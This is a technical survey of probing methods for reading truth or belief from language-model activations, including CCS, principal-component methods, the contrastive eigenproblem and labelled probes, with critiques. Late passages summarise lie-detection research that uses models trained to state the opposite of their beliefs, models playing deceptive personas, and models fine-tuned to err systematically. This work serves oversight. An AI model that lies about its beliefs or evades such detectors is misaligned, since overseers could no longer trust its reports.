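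Burns and colleagues also propose a way to set the sign without labels. If the probe correctly puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The group in which the probe puts this joint statement is therefore the false one. The method requires the model to represent the truth of conjunctions and the probe to classify them correctly, and they describe it only as possible in principle.

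Centring can also depend on labels, since it removes the truth signal if every right answer is "Yes". *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* examines less extreme imbalances. CCS performed considerably worse on a dataset of film reviews once the split between the two answers reached 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the drop came at about 10 to 90.

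The earlier formula, in which *t* is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", shows why the damage is gradual. If *m* is the average of *t*, centring leaves a truth difference of 2(*t* − *m*)*d* in each pair. With 90% "Yes" answers, *m* is 0.8 and the "Yes" pairs keep only 0.4*d*, a fifth of what they would have in a balanced set, so a little noise can put them on the wrong side. The variance along the truth direction also falls to 36% of its balanced value, which makes truth harder to find. Researchers can't guarantee balance without knowing the answers, and some of the questions that most need an unlabelled method, such as whether a proposed plan is catastrophic, should nearly always have the same answer.

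### How much the CCS loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same pairs. One of them, called CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component), takes the difference within each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most:

*w* = the unit vector that maximises Var[*w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)]

In the example, the differences are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so all the variance is along the first axis. CRC-TPC needs labels only to set the sign, and standard software computes it exactly, with no random starting point. It averaged 70.1%, and a variant that searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters averaged 70.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and the standard error was at most about 0.8 points, so the specially designed loss in CCS added very little on average.

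This is less surprising than it looks. EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on CCS, points out that the variance of a difference has three parts. If *a* = *w* · *x*⁺ and *b* = *w* · *x*⁻ are the scores of the two members, then

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*)

The first two parts are large when the scores are spread out, which resembles confidence. The last adds to the total when one member scores high and the other low, which resembles consistency. CRC-TPC therefore favours much the same things as CCS, although nobody designed it to. It typically fails when some feature other than truth varies most between the members of a pair, because it then finds that feature instead.

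Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, studied how CCS balances these aims. Let *S* be the average of [*w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)]², which measures how far apart the members of a pair are, and let *M* be the average of [*w* · (*x*⁺ + *x*⁻)]², which measures how far their midpoint is from zero. Their midpoint-displacement method finds the unit vector that minimises

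λ*M* − (1 − λ)*S*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the same as CRC-TPC. The directions were most like those of CCS when λ was at least 0.9, which suggests that CCS mostly keeps midpoints near zero and gives much less weight to separating the pairs.

A different balance scored higher. Fry and colleagues averaged results over five datasets and three models, testing one of the models at two places. CCS reached 71.1%, CRC-TPC 73.1%, and the new method 75.6%. But they used labels to choose λ for the new method, so it isn't fair to compare it with the other two, which used none. They conclude that CCS succeeds more because of the paired data than because of its particular loss.

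That seems right about averages, but the choice of method can matter a great deal in a given case. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, CCS had 52% accuracy with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, and CRC-TPC had 78%. With the decoder's activations, CCS reached 98% and CRC-TPC 87%. The CCS outputs were closer to 0 and 1 for the encoder than for the decoder, even though the encoder probe was nearly useless, so more extreme outputs did not mean higher accuracy. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating these outputs as probabilities, and the arbitrary length of *w* is another reason to stop.

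They also tested random directions, with no fitting, and these averaged 64% accuracy. Choosing the better sign for each direction explains only a little of this, since a probe whose answers were unrelated to the truth would still average about 52% on 400 test questions after that choice. The rest must come from the pairs, which carry so much information about the answer that many directions pick up some of it.

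A replication with UnifiedQA and GPT-J found a stronger version of the same result. On some easy datasets, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy, so a CCS probe with 95% accuracy makes a fifth as many errors as an untrained one, rather than the tenth that a 50% baseline would imply. The replication also fitted CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy had fallen only slightly after 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. CCS had therefore found one of many directions that predict the answer, rather than a unique truth direction.

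When the replication instead removed the direction between the average true activation and the average false one, both CCS and logistic regression fell to chance. A single direction can therefore hold everything that a linear probe can use, and CCS finds a direction that overlaps with it. So the 20 directions don't show that the model stores the answer in 20 separate places. An experiment that deletes the CCS direction to test the effect of removing information about truth would leave most of that information in place.

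Some of the CCS probes also overfitted. Their loss on new data was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that assigns every input a probability of 0.4. They often classified both members of a pair as true, or both as false, but still ranked them correctly. Their accuracy seems to come from finding a useful part of the activations, and is little evidence that their probabilities are logically consistent.

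### Linear Artificial Tomography

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023), also uses the top principal component, but it was designed for pairs whose two sides always differ in the target property. An example is the same statement under an honest and a dishonest instruction, with activations *h*⁺ and *h*⁻. Centring each side would remove the constant difference between them, so LAT leaves the activations uncentred and reverses every other difference:

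*w* = the top principal component of the vectors (−1)ⁱ(*h*⁺ᵢ − *h*⁻ᵢ)

The reversals are needed because a principal component describes variation around the average. If every difference were roughly *d*, the average would also be roughly *d*, and subtracting it would leave only noise. After the reversals, half of the differences are near *d* and half are near −*d*, so most of the variation is along *d*. The researcher needs to know which activations form a pair, and needs a few labelled examples to set the component's sign.

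When LAT fails, it typically picks up the wording of the instructions rather than the target property. It also discards the researcher's knowledge of which side of each pair is which. Averaging the differences *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ would use that information and also determine the direction's sign.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

With labels, the simplest direction runs from the average false activation to the average true one:

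*w* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false)

For complete pairs, the difference of means equals the average of *t*(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻), with *t* as before. If the right answers in the example are "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "No", every term is (2, 0), so the direction is also (2, 0). The labels also determine its sign. The method has nothing to tune, and each new pair makes the average more precise. But the direction also picks up any other feature that tends to accompany truth in the data.

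Logistic regression on the differences uses the same labels and finds the *w* that minimises the average of

log(1 + exp[−*t* *w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)])

usually with a penalty on the length of *w*. The quantity in the exponent is strongly negative when the probe ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, and the loss is then close to zero. The typical failure is overfitting. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and with fewer pairs than coordinates there is almost always some direction that classifies every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. The penalty helps, but only accuracy on new pairs can show whether the probe has learned anything. The supervised probes of Burns and colleagues had twice as many coefficients, since they took both activations as input instead of the difference.

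Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even with plenty of data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a picture, and a numerical example shows the same thing. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The true statements are then at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which correctly describes how truth changes an activation. But as a classifier with a threshold of zero, it misclassifies (−1, −2) and (1, 2). Logistic regression on these four points would find the direction (1, −1), which gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones a score of −1.

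So (1, −1) is better for reading truth, while (2, 0) is better for changing it. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), a true one with the unrelated feature unchanged. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) would change that feature too. When classifying more data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two classes, which corrects for features like this one. They leave out this correction when classifying new kinds of data, where those features may behave differently. For their larger models, plain difference of means was about as accurate on other datasets as logistic regression and CCS, and pushing activations along it usually changed the models' answers more.

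Taking the difference within each pair removes much of the conflict between the two methods. If (3, 2) and (1, 2) belong to the same question, the unrelated feature cancels and their difference is (2, 0). Both methods would then find the first axis. They can still find different directions when other features vary within pairs, such as the sentiment of the two possible answers.

### The contrastive eigenproblem

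Schouten and Bloem investigated why CCS results vary so much with the random starting point. They fitted probes to activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B on nine datasets, with 30 random starts for each. On statements about cities, every probe had about 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about how one sentence relates to another, probes that used the answer word averaged 71% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

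Schouten and Bloem first trained probes with only one of the two losses on five datasets where CCS worked well. With confidence alone, accuracy was between 81% and 100%, close to that of full CCS. With consistency alone, it was between 60% and 70%. This result is surprising if the confidence loss only prevents the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5, so they blocked that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of *w* and by excluding directions along which the training data don't vary. Neither change made up for the missing confidence loss.

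We can see why by adding a third coordinate to the earlier example, with values close to zero in every activation. The direction (0, 0, 3) would then give every answer a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair would add up to about one. The probe would look consistent only because the activations barely vary along its direction. Schouten and Bloem found that probes trained on consistency alone tend to use directions with little variance. The confidence loss pulls probes towards directions with more variance, whether or not those directions have anything to do with truth.

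They propose measuring consistency relative to the variance already present. Let *X*⁺ and *X*⁻ be matrices whose rows are the activations *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and let *X* contain all the rows of both. The matrix *C* = *X*⁺ + *X*⁻ keeps what the members of each pair share, and *D* = *X*⁻ − *X*⁺ keeps what differs. The method looks for directions *v* that satisfy

(*D*ᵀ*D* − *X*ᵀ*X*)*v* = μ*v*

A vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks in this way is an eigenvector, and μ is its eigenvalue. Here μ measures how much more the differences vary along *v* than the original activations do. The probe uses the eigenvector with the largest μ. Replacing *D* with *C* in the equation gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order, so the probe would then use the one with the smallest eigenvalue.

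For the four pairs, both coordinates can be worked out separately:

| Sum of squares | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (*X*ᵀ*X*) | 8 | 32 |
| Differences (*D*ᵀ*D*) | 16 | 0 |
| Sums (*C*ᵀ*C*) | 0 | 64 |
| Eigenvalue using *D* | 16 − 8 = 8 | 0 − 32 = −32 |
| Eigenvalue using *C* | 0 − 8 = −8 | 64 − 32 = 32 |

Whichever equation we use, the method picks the first axis, as CCS did. It needs labels only to set the sign, and it gives the same answer every time. A second version divides the variances instead of subtracting them. The ratio for the differences is 16/8 = 2 on the first axis and 0/32 = 0 on the second, so this version also picks the first axis.

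Schouten and Bloem compared the methods using activations from both the answer word and the full stop after it. For CCS, the table shows the median accuracy over 30 starts, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The eigenproblem is the version that subtracts.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | CRC-TPC, answer | Eigenproblem, answer | CCS, full stop | CRC-TPC, full stop | Eigenproblem, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
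| Number comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 84 | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 |
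| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 53 | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 50 | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 |

The eigenproblem is about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS is reliable. On other datasets, its accuracy usually falls between those of the best and worst CCS runs. Its advantage is therefore stability, and it also performs poorly on the datasets where CCS fails.

On three datasets, CRC-TPC is accurate at the answer word but much worse at the full stop. The truth direction was still present at the full stop, but it didn't have the most variance. The second principal component had 97% accuracy for statements about cities, and the fourth had 94% for number comparisons. Suppose, for example, that the scores along a topic direction have a variance of 100 on each side of the pairs and a covariance of 90, because both members concern nearly the same topic. Their difference has a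 variance of 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. If truth has a variance of 1 on each side and a covariance of −1, its difference has a variance of only 4, so CRC-TPC returns the topic direction. The eigenproblem also subtracts the original variances, which leaves 20 − 200 = −180 for the topic and 4 − 2 = 2 for truth.

As this example suggests, the subtraction leaves only the −2Cov(*a*, *b*) term of EleutherAI's formula. Fry and colleagues' midpoint-displacement method gives the same eigenproblem when λ is ½. All these methods therefore use the same few quantities but weight them differently.

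### What the eigenvalues reveal about the pairs

The eigenproblem produces a full list of directions. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as Schouten and Bloem found for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were spread more evenly for SNLI, and in general for the datasets where CCS was unreliable. If several directions separate the pairs about equally well, a random search may end up at any of them, which explains why the starting point matters.

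COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, had two eigenvalues that stood out. Each question gives an event and asks which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant choices from pleasant ones. The unpleasant choice scored higher whether or not it was the likelier one. When the event was a host serving dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious", the likelier effect, scored −2.3. When the event was a smoke alarm going off, burning dinner, the likelier cause, scored higher than lighting a candle.

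The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of the 30 CCS probes and 53% for the first direction. Llama-2-7B therefore represented something about which choice was right, but the label-free methods mostly missed it because the choices also differed in sentiment. The second principal component of the plain differences reached 71%, so the benefit comes from looking beyond the first direction and doesn't depend on the eigenproblem.

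A researcher still has to recognize that the second direction is the useful one. Schouten and Bloem did so by reading examples and checking accuracy against labels, but trying many directions, like trying many layers, can produce a good result by luck. Without labels, a flat list of eigenvalues suggests that the pairs may be poor, but it can't be used to identify truth. A single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the probe is good either, since the pairs may isolate the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues strengthen this objection by proving that CCS can fit features unrelated to truth.

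Researchers can also use the same approach to look for several features deliberately. Schouten and Bloem used statements that pair a city with the correct or incorrect country, in both affirmed and negated forms, and recovered three orthogonal directions. These correspond to whether the whole statement is true, whether its unnegated version is true, and whether it contains a negation. This result fits Bürger and colleagues' account of truth and polarity.

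### Whether better objectives generalise better

EleutherAI's VINC-S method combines several of these ideas. It chooses the unit vector *w* that maximises

*w*ᵀ(α*A*₁ + β*A*₂ + γ*A*₃ + δ*A*₄)*w*

where *A*₁ contains the variances of the two sides and *A*₃ contains their covariance with its sign reversed. The other terms are new. *A*₂ penalises directions that give different scores to rewordings of the same statement, and *A*₄ is optional and uses labels to favour the difference of means. The four weights are for the researcher to set. The solution is again an eigenvector, and labelled examples settle its sign.

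EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it mentions "Alice". They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and applied them to harder questions with Bob. Averaged over layers, the best VINC-S settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for difference of means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. EleutherAI describes this part of the project as largely unsuccessful.

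The best settings used the variance term and gave no weight to negative covariance, since including it slightly hurt performance. The eigenproblem does nearly the opposite, using only negative covariance. Schouten and Bloem tested probes on more data of the same kind, while EleutherAI changed both the difficulty and the context, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. EleutherAI also acknowledges that the activations used for fitting came from a different position than those the fine-tuning had affected most directly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an objective closer to the logic of truth will produce a probe that works more widely.

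### Choosing a method

If reliable labels are available, there is little reason not to use them. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS. Logistic regression on the differences is a good choice for classifying more data of the same kind when there are many more pairs than coordinates. With a few dozen or a few hundred pairs, difference of means is safer because it has no individual coefficients to overfit. It is also the better first choice for steering and other experiments that change activations, even when another direction classifies more accurately.

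Without labels, the eigenproblem is a better default than CCS. It is about as accurate, does not depend on a random starting point, and indicates when the pairs differ in several ways. CRC-TPC is a sensible check, especially at the answer word. If the two methods disagree, it is worth reading the examples with extreme scores on each of the first few directions before trusting any of those directions. CCS is mainly useful for comparison with earlier results. A handful of labels should be used to set the direction's sign, and a larger set to measure its accuracy, with random directions as the baseline instead of 50%.

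The hardest case, which motivated CCS, is when a model may know the answer and people don't. Researchers can fit a probe using labels on easier questions, but the probe must then work on harder ones. Methods without labels avoid that step only if truth is the main difference within the new pairs, which is difficult to check without answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a broader class of methods for getting models to perform well on tasks that people can't supervise. They tested methods without labels, methods that learn from easier questions, and combinations of the two. None did reliably well on all three of the paper's challenges.

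## Why a well-fitted probe may read something other than belief

A probe can meet its objective almost perfectly and still track something other than what the model believes. In methods without labels, this can happen because many features satisfy the objective as well as truth does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for CCS and gives examples in real models. Labels rule out many of these features, but they record what people consider true, which may differ from what the model believes.

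### Two theorems about the CCS loss

The CCS loss is lowest when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one and one of them is zero. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would behave this way. But by the first theorem, for any yes-or-no feature of a question, some probe tracks that feature with zero loss.

To prove it, take a feature that has nothing to do with the right answer, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and the "No" version the probability *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*:

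| Question | Right answer | *h* | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can pigs fly? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The consistency loss is [*h* + (1 − *h*) − 1]², which is zero whatever *h* is. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, which is also zero because *h* is always 0 or 1. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it labels every question about an animal "Yes" and every other question "No". It gets one of the three right, and a probe that got all three right would have the same loss.

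The same argument applies to features that aren't about animals. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and for each one there is a probe with zero loss. For 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ ways, only one of which is entirely correct.

The first theorem uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a logistic function never quite reaches. The second also covers the values in between. For any probe and any list of answers, right or wrong, there is another probe that gives exactly the listed answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the list, the new probe replaces both probabilities in the pair with one minus their value.

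For example, suppose a probe gives "Can pigs fly? Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "Can pigs fly? No" a probability of 0.7, so its answer is "No". The replacements are 0.8 and 0.3, which change the answer to "Yes". Both pairs have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a symmetric confidence loss of 0.04. The original confidence loss would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, which is why the theorem uses the symmetric version. The sign problem described earlier is the special case in which every answer is reversed.

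### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem implies that CCS will find such a probe in practice. The probes in the proofs can be any function of the question, while CCS normally fits a linear probe to a model's activations.

A linear probe that detected animals would give a high probability to both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", because both mention an animal, so it would have a large consistency loss. The probe in the proof has to score the "Yes" version higher for questions about animals and the "No" version higher for all other questions. A linear probe can do that only if the activations encode this combination of topic and answer along some direction.

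Models may well encode some combinations of this kind. Laurito and colleagues used the same idea to explain why centring fails to remove random words. A linear probe can also overfit to arbitrary answers, but its loss should then be much higher on new pairs. Testing on new pairs doesn't detect a probe that reads a feature other than belief if the model actually represents that feature.

The theorems therefore show that minimizing the loss does not by itself give reason to expect a probe that tracks truth. If CCS finds truth, it is because truth happens to be easy to find in the activations, which depends on the model, the prompt and the fitting procedure.

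### Random words, opinions and prompts

To test what CCS finds, Farquhar and colleagues compared standard prompts with versions that differed only in wording. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned variant T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B. Besides CCS, they tested CRC-TPC and *k*-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

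Their first experiment was the "Banana" and "Shed" test that Laurito and colleagues later repeated on other models. With Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. CRC-TPC and *k*-means instead predicted the random word accurately. The CCS runs differed only in their starting point, yet the resulting probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

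The models still represented the sentiment of the reviews, but the random word was more prominent. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, although the reported figures are for the data it was trained on. In another dataset, where the task was to choose the topic of a text, the right choice was more prominent than the random word, and CRC-TPC and *k*-means did well. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the random words.

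Real datasets rarely contain words like these, so the second experiment added an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and ended with her randomly chosen view of the review, either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". All three methods mostly predicted Alice's view rather than the sentiment, and this time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. Stating her view once was enough with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but with T5-FLAN-XXL the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similarly clear result.

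The experiment shows that the probes missed the sentiment of the review, but not what they detected instead. They may have detected Alice's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the two opinion words in the prompt match. Likelihood could also explain the results, since Alice's word is the natural continuation of a prompt in which everyone copies her.

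In a third experiment, the probes had no matching words to detect. Each prompt gave a few examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she opposed capitalism. The prompt ended with a text she had not yet answered, and half of these final texts were about companies. On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes fitted to Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they performed well on other topics. CRC-TPC and *k*-means remained accurate, as did the probes fitted to T5-FLAN-XXL. Alice's wrong answer was still the more likely continuation of the prompt, so these CCS probes may have been tracking likelihood rather than her beliefs. The same researchers also looked for probes that tracked the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but most of the probes they found were inaccurate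 and inconsistent. There is therefore good evidence that unsupervised probes can find a prominent distraction, but weaker evidence that they find a character's beliefs.

The researchers also tried three natural prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One was plain, one asked for careful and literal answers, and one attributed those instructions to a professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and *k*-means. The improvement did not depend on introducing a character, since the literal prompt had none. Differences between prompts were less systematic in the other two models, and most results for T5-11B were near chance.

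Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions like these shouldn't matter to a probe that detects knowledge. This seems too strong, because an instruction to think carefully could change what the model works out about the answer. Sensitivity to the prompt is still a practical problem, because the researchers could tell which prompt worked best only by using the right answers. Someone using an unsupervised probe on questions that nobody can answer would have to choose a prompt without them.

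### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simpler material, short statements about science and companies. They paired each statement with its negation and fitted probes to activations from LLaMA 30b. The probes had a loss close to zero but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy for a CCS probe is 50%, because researchers choose whichever sign makes it more accurate.

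For probes with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, they could often tell what had gone wrong. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect negation:

| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the last) | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

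A probe can satisfy both parts of the loss by calling every affirmative statement true and every negated one false. About half of the affirmative statements were false, so such a probe is right about half the time.

Levinstein and Herrmann had centred and rescaled each side, but these probes could still detect negation because they weren't linear. After centring, a linear probe has the same average score for affirmative and negated statements, so it can't separate them by a constant difference. A neural network can use other differences, such as the shape of each cluster.

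But linear probes did no better. Their loss was between 0.002 and 0.004 and their accuracy between 53% and 56%. Negation is a less convincing explanation here. Overfitting is possible, since there were only 550 negated statements about companies and each activation has thousands of coordinates. Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that a CCS probe can have a low loss and still give almost useless answers. They don't show that CCS always fails on simple statements, and Schouten and Bloem later got 99% accuracy from linear CCS probes on Llama-2-7B for statements about cities.

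Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes also had trouble with negation. Besides the below-chance results for scientific facts, probes that classified affirmative statements about companies with 72% to 77% accuracy were only 43% to 56% accurate on negated ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative statements about companies and a set of negated scientific facts to the training data, accuracy on negated statements about companies rose only to between 57% and 63%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the original datasets but not more generally.

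### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* challenges that conclusion. A probe can't find a direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements if the model doesn't have one. To test this, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, which covered the same facts and differed only in syntax. They used logistic regression, difference of means, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes) and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

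| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice of probe made little difference. This suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from the weaker models themselves, and that a more elaborate probe would not have fixed it.

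Two details make the evidence less decisive. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, though a probe with 0.55 would be nearly useless. The researchers also used a single layer for each model, chosen by how well it separated true from false statements. In Llama-2-7B, almost no topic showed clear separation at any layer up to the middle of the network. Poulis and colleagues found that the same probe can rank negated statements backwards at one layer and correctly at a later one. Some of the improvement in the table could therefore come from how deep the chosen layer was in each model.

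The researchers also tested whether their probes created the separation themselves. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted new probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation comes from the model's training and not from the probes. But models also learn in training which sentences are likely and which claims are popular, so this test can't rule out that the probes read those features instead of truth.

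The reply explains the cause of some failures persuasively, but anyone using a probe still faces the difficulty. If a weak model has no consistent truth direction, a labelled probe can still do very well on affirmative statements by detecting something else, and a researcher who tested only those statements would not notice. Even in a stronger model, passing the negation test doesn't establish what a probe reads. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* itself suggests that truth probes are likely to capture an overlap between objective facts and what people widely accept.

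### Why labels do not remove the problem

Labels would have prevented several of the failures above. A probe that detects "Banana" would classify half of the reviews correctly, so logistic regression would produce one that detects sentiment instead. But labels can't separate truth from a feature that matches them throughout the training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect, among many other properties, whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, true and socially acceptable to say, or believed by most Westerners. More varied data can eliminate some of these, but researchers can only include statements that they can label with confidence. This excludes statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Truth, textbooks and common opinion agree on most of the statements that remain. *Open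 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the broader point that a probe can only find concepts that someone has already defined precisely enough to produce good data, and that even CCS needs clear positive and negative cases.

The problem is worse if the aim is to read belief, because a perfect belief probe would have to disagree with the labels whenever the model is mistaken. If a model is wrong about 30 of 1,000 labelled statements, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will have an accuracy of 97%. If the model also represents what reference books say, a probe that reads that representation could reach 100%, and fitting would favour it. A model may well represent both, since it could have learned that a textbook gives one answer while treating another as true in its own reasoning.

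One response is to keep only statements that the model almost certainly gets right. But on such easy facts, truth and the model's belief almost certainly coincide, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. Another response is to label each statement with what the model believes, but this requires a way to find out what it believes. Using the model's own answers as labels would train the probe to predict what the model says. Farquhar and colleagues, who regard labelled methods as a serious alternative, note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

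Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between information and belief with a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a labelled probe could make accurate predictions from a model's activations without reading the model's beliefs, because it is fitted only to predict the labels.

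Researchers can partly get around the lack of belief labels by building models whose beliefs are easier to establish. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney checked their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The paper tests four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that reads the chain of thought. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, all four did better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the probes and the classifier did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of text to verify the beliefs.

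Role-play creates a similar difficulty, because a persona can treat false claims as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested its eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, especially on comparisons between correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona. The paper recommends training data in which truth varies independently of features that usually accompany it. This would help, but someone would have to think of each feature in advance.

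### Whether stronger conditions could narrow the candidates

Defenders of unsupervised probes can accept the theorems and reply that CCS uses only one weak rule of logic, and that adding more rules would exclude many of the irrelevant features. For example, the animal probe gives "Cats are mammals" a probability of 1 and "Paris is in France" a probability of 0. It also gives "Cats are mammals and Paris is in France" a probability of 1, because that statement mentions an animal. But a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so a loss that included conjunctions would penalise this probe. Requiring similar scores for rewordings of a statement, as EleutherAI's method does, could exclude features that depend on particular phrases.

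Better pairs and better normalisation could help in the same way. Laurito and colleagues accept the criticism that ordinary centring removes the most prominent difference within pairs and that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Their cluster normalisation removes some of these other differences and recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. This is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that future methods would avoid the most trivial distractions.

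The critics reply that some alternatives to truth are just as coherent as truth. If Alice has consistent opinions, she will reject the negation of anything she accepts, accept a conjunction only if she accepts both parts, and give the same verdict on a reworded statement. A probe that read her opinions would pass all these tests. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even requiring a probe to satisfy every axiom of probability would exclude some features but not come close to isolating truth. Coherence can therefore narrow the candidates to directions that resemble somebody's beliefs, but it can't determine whose beliefs they are.

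Collin Burns has suggested that if only a few features in a model behave like beliefs, researchers might be able to list them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A language model can represent a very large number of features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict text from the internet.

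Neither side has counted these features, so their number is unknown. Even so, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle single out one candidate from a thousand, because each answer can halve the number that remain. This works only if the model's own beliefs are on the list and researchers know what the model believes about each question. Human labels help to exclude candidates that are wrong about things people know, but they can't distinguish a model's beliefs from those of a well-informed character it represents if the two differ only on questions that people can't answer.

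## Testing whether a probe reads what the model believes

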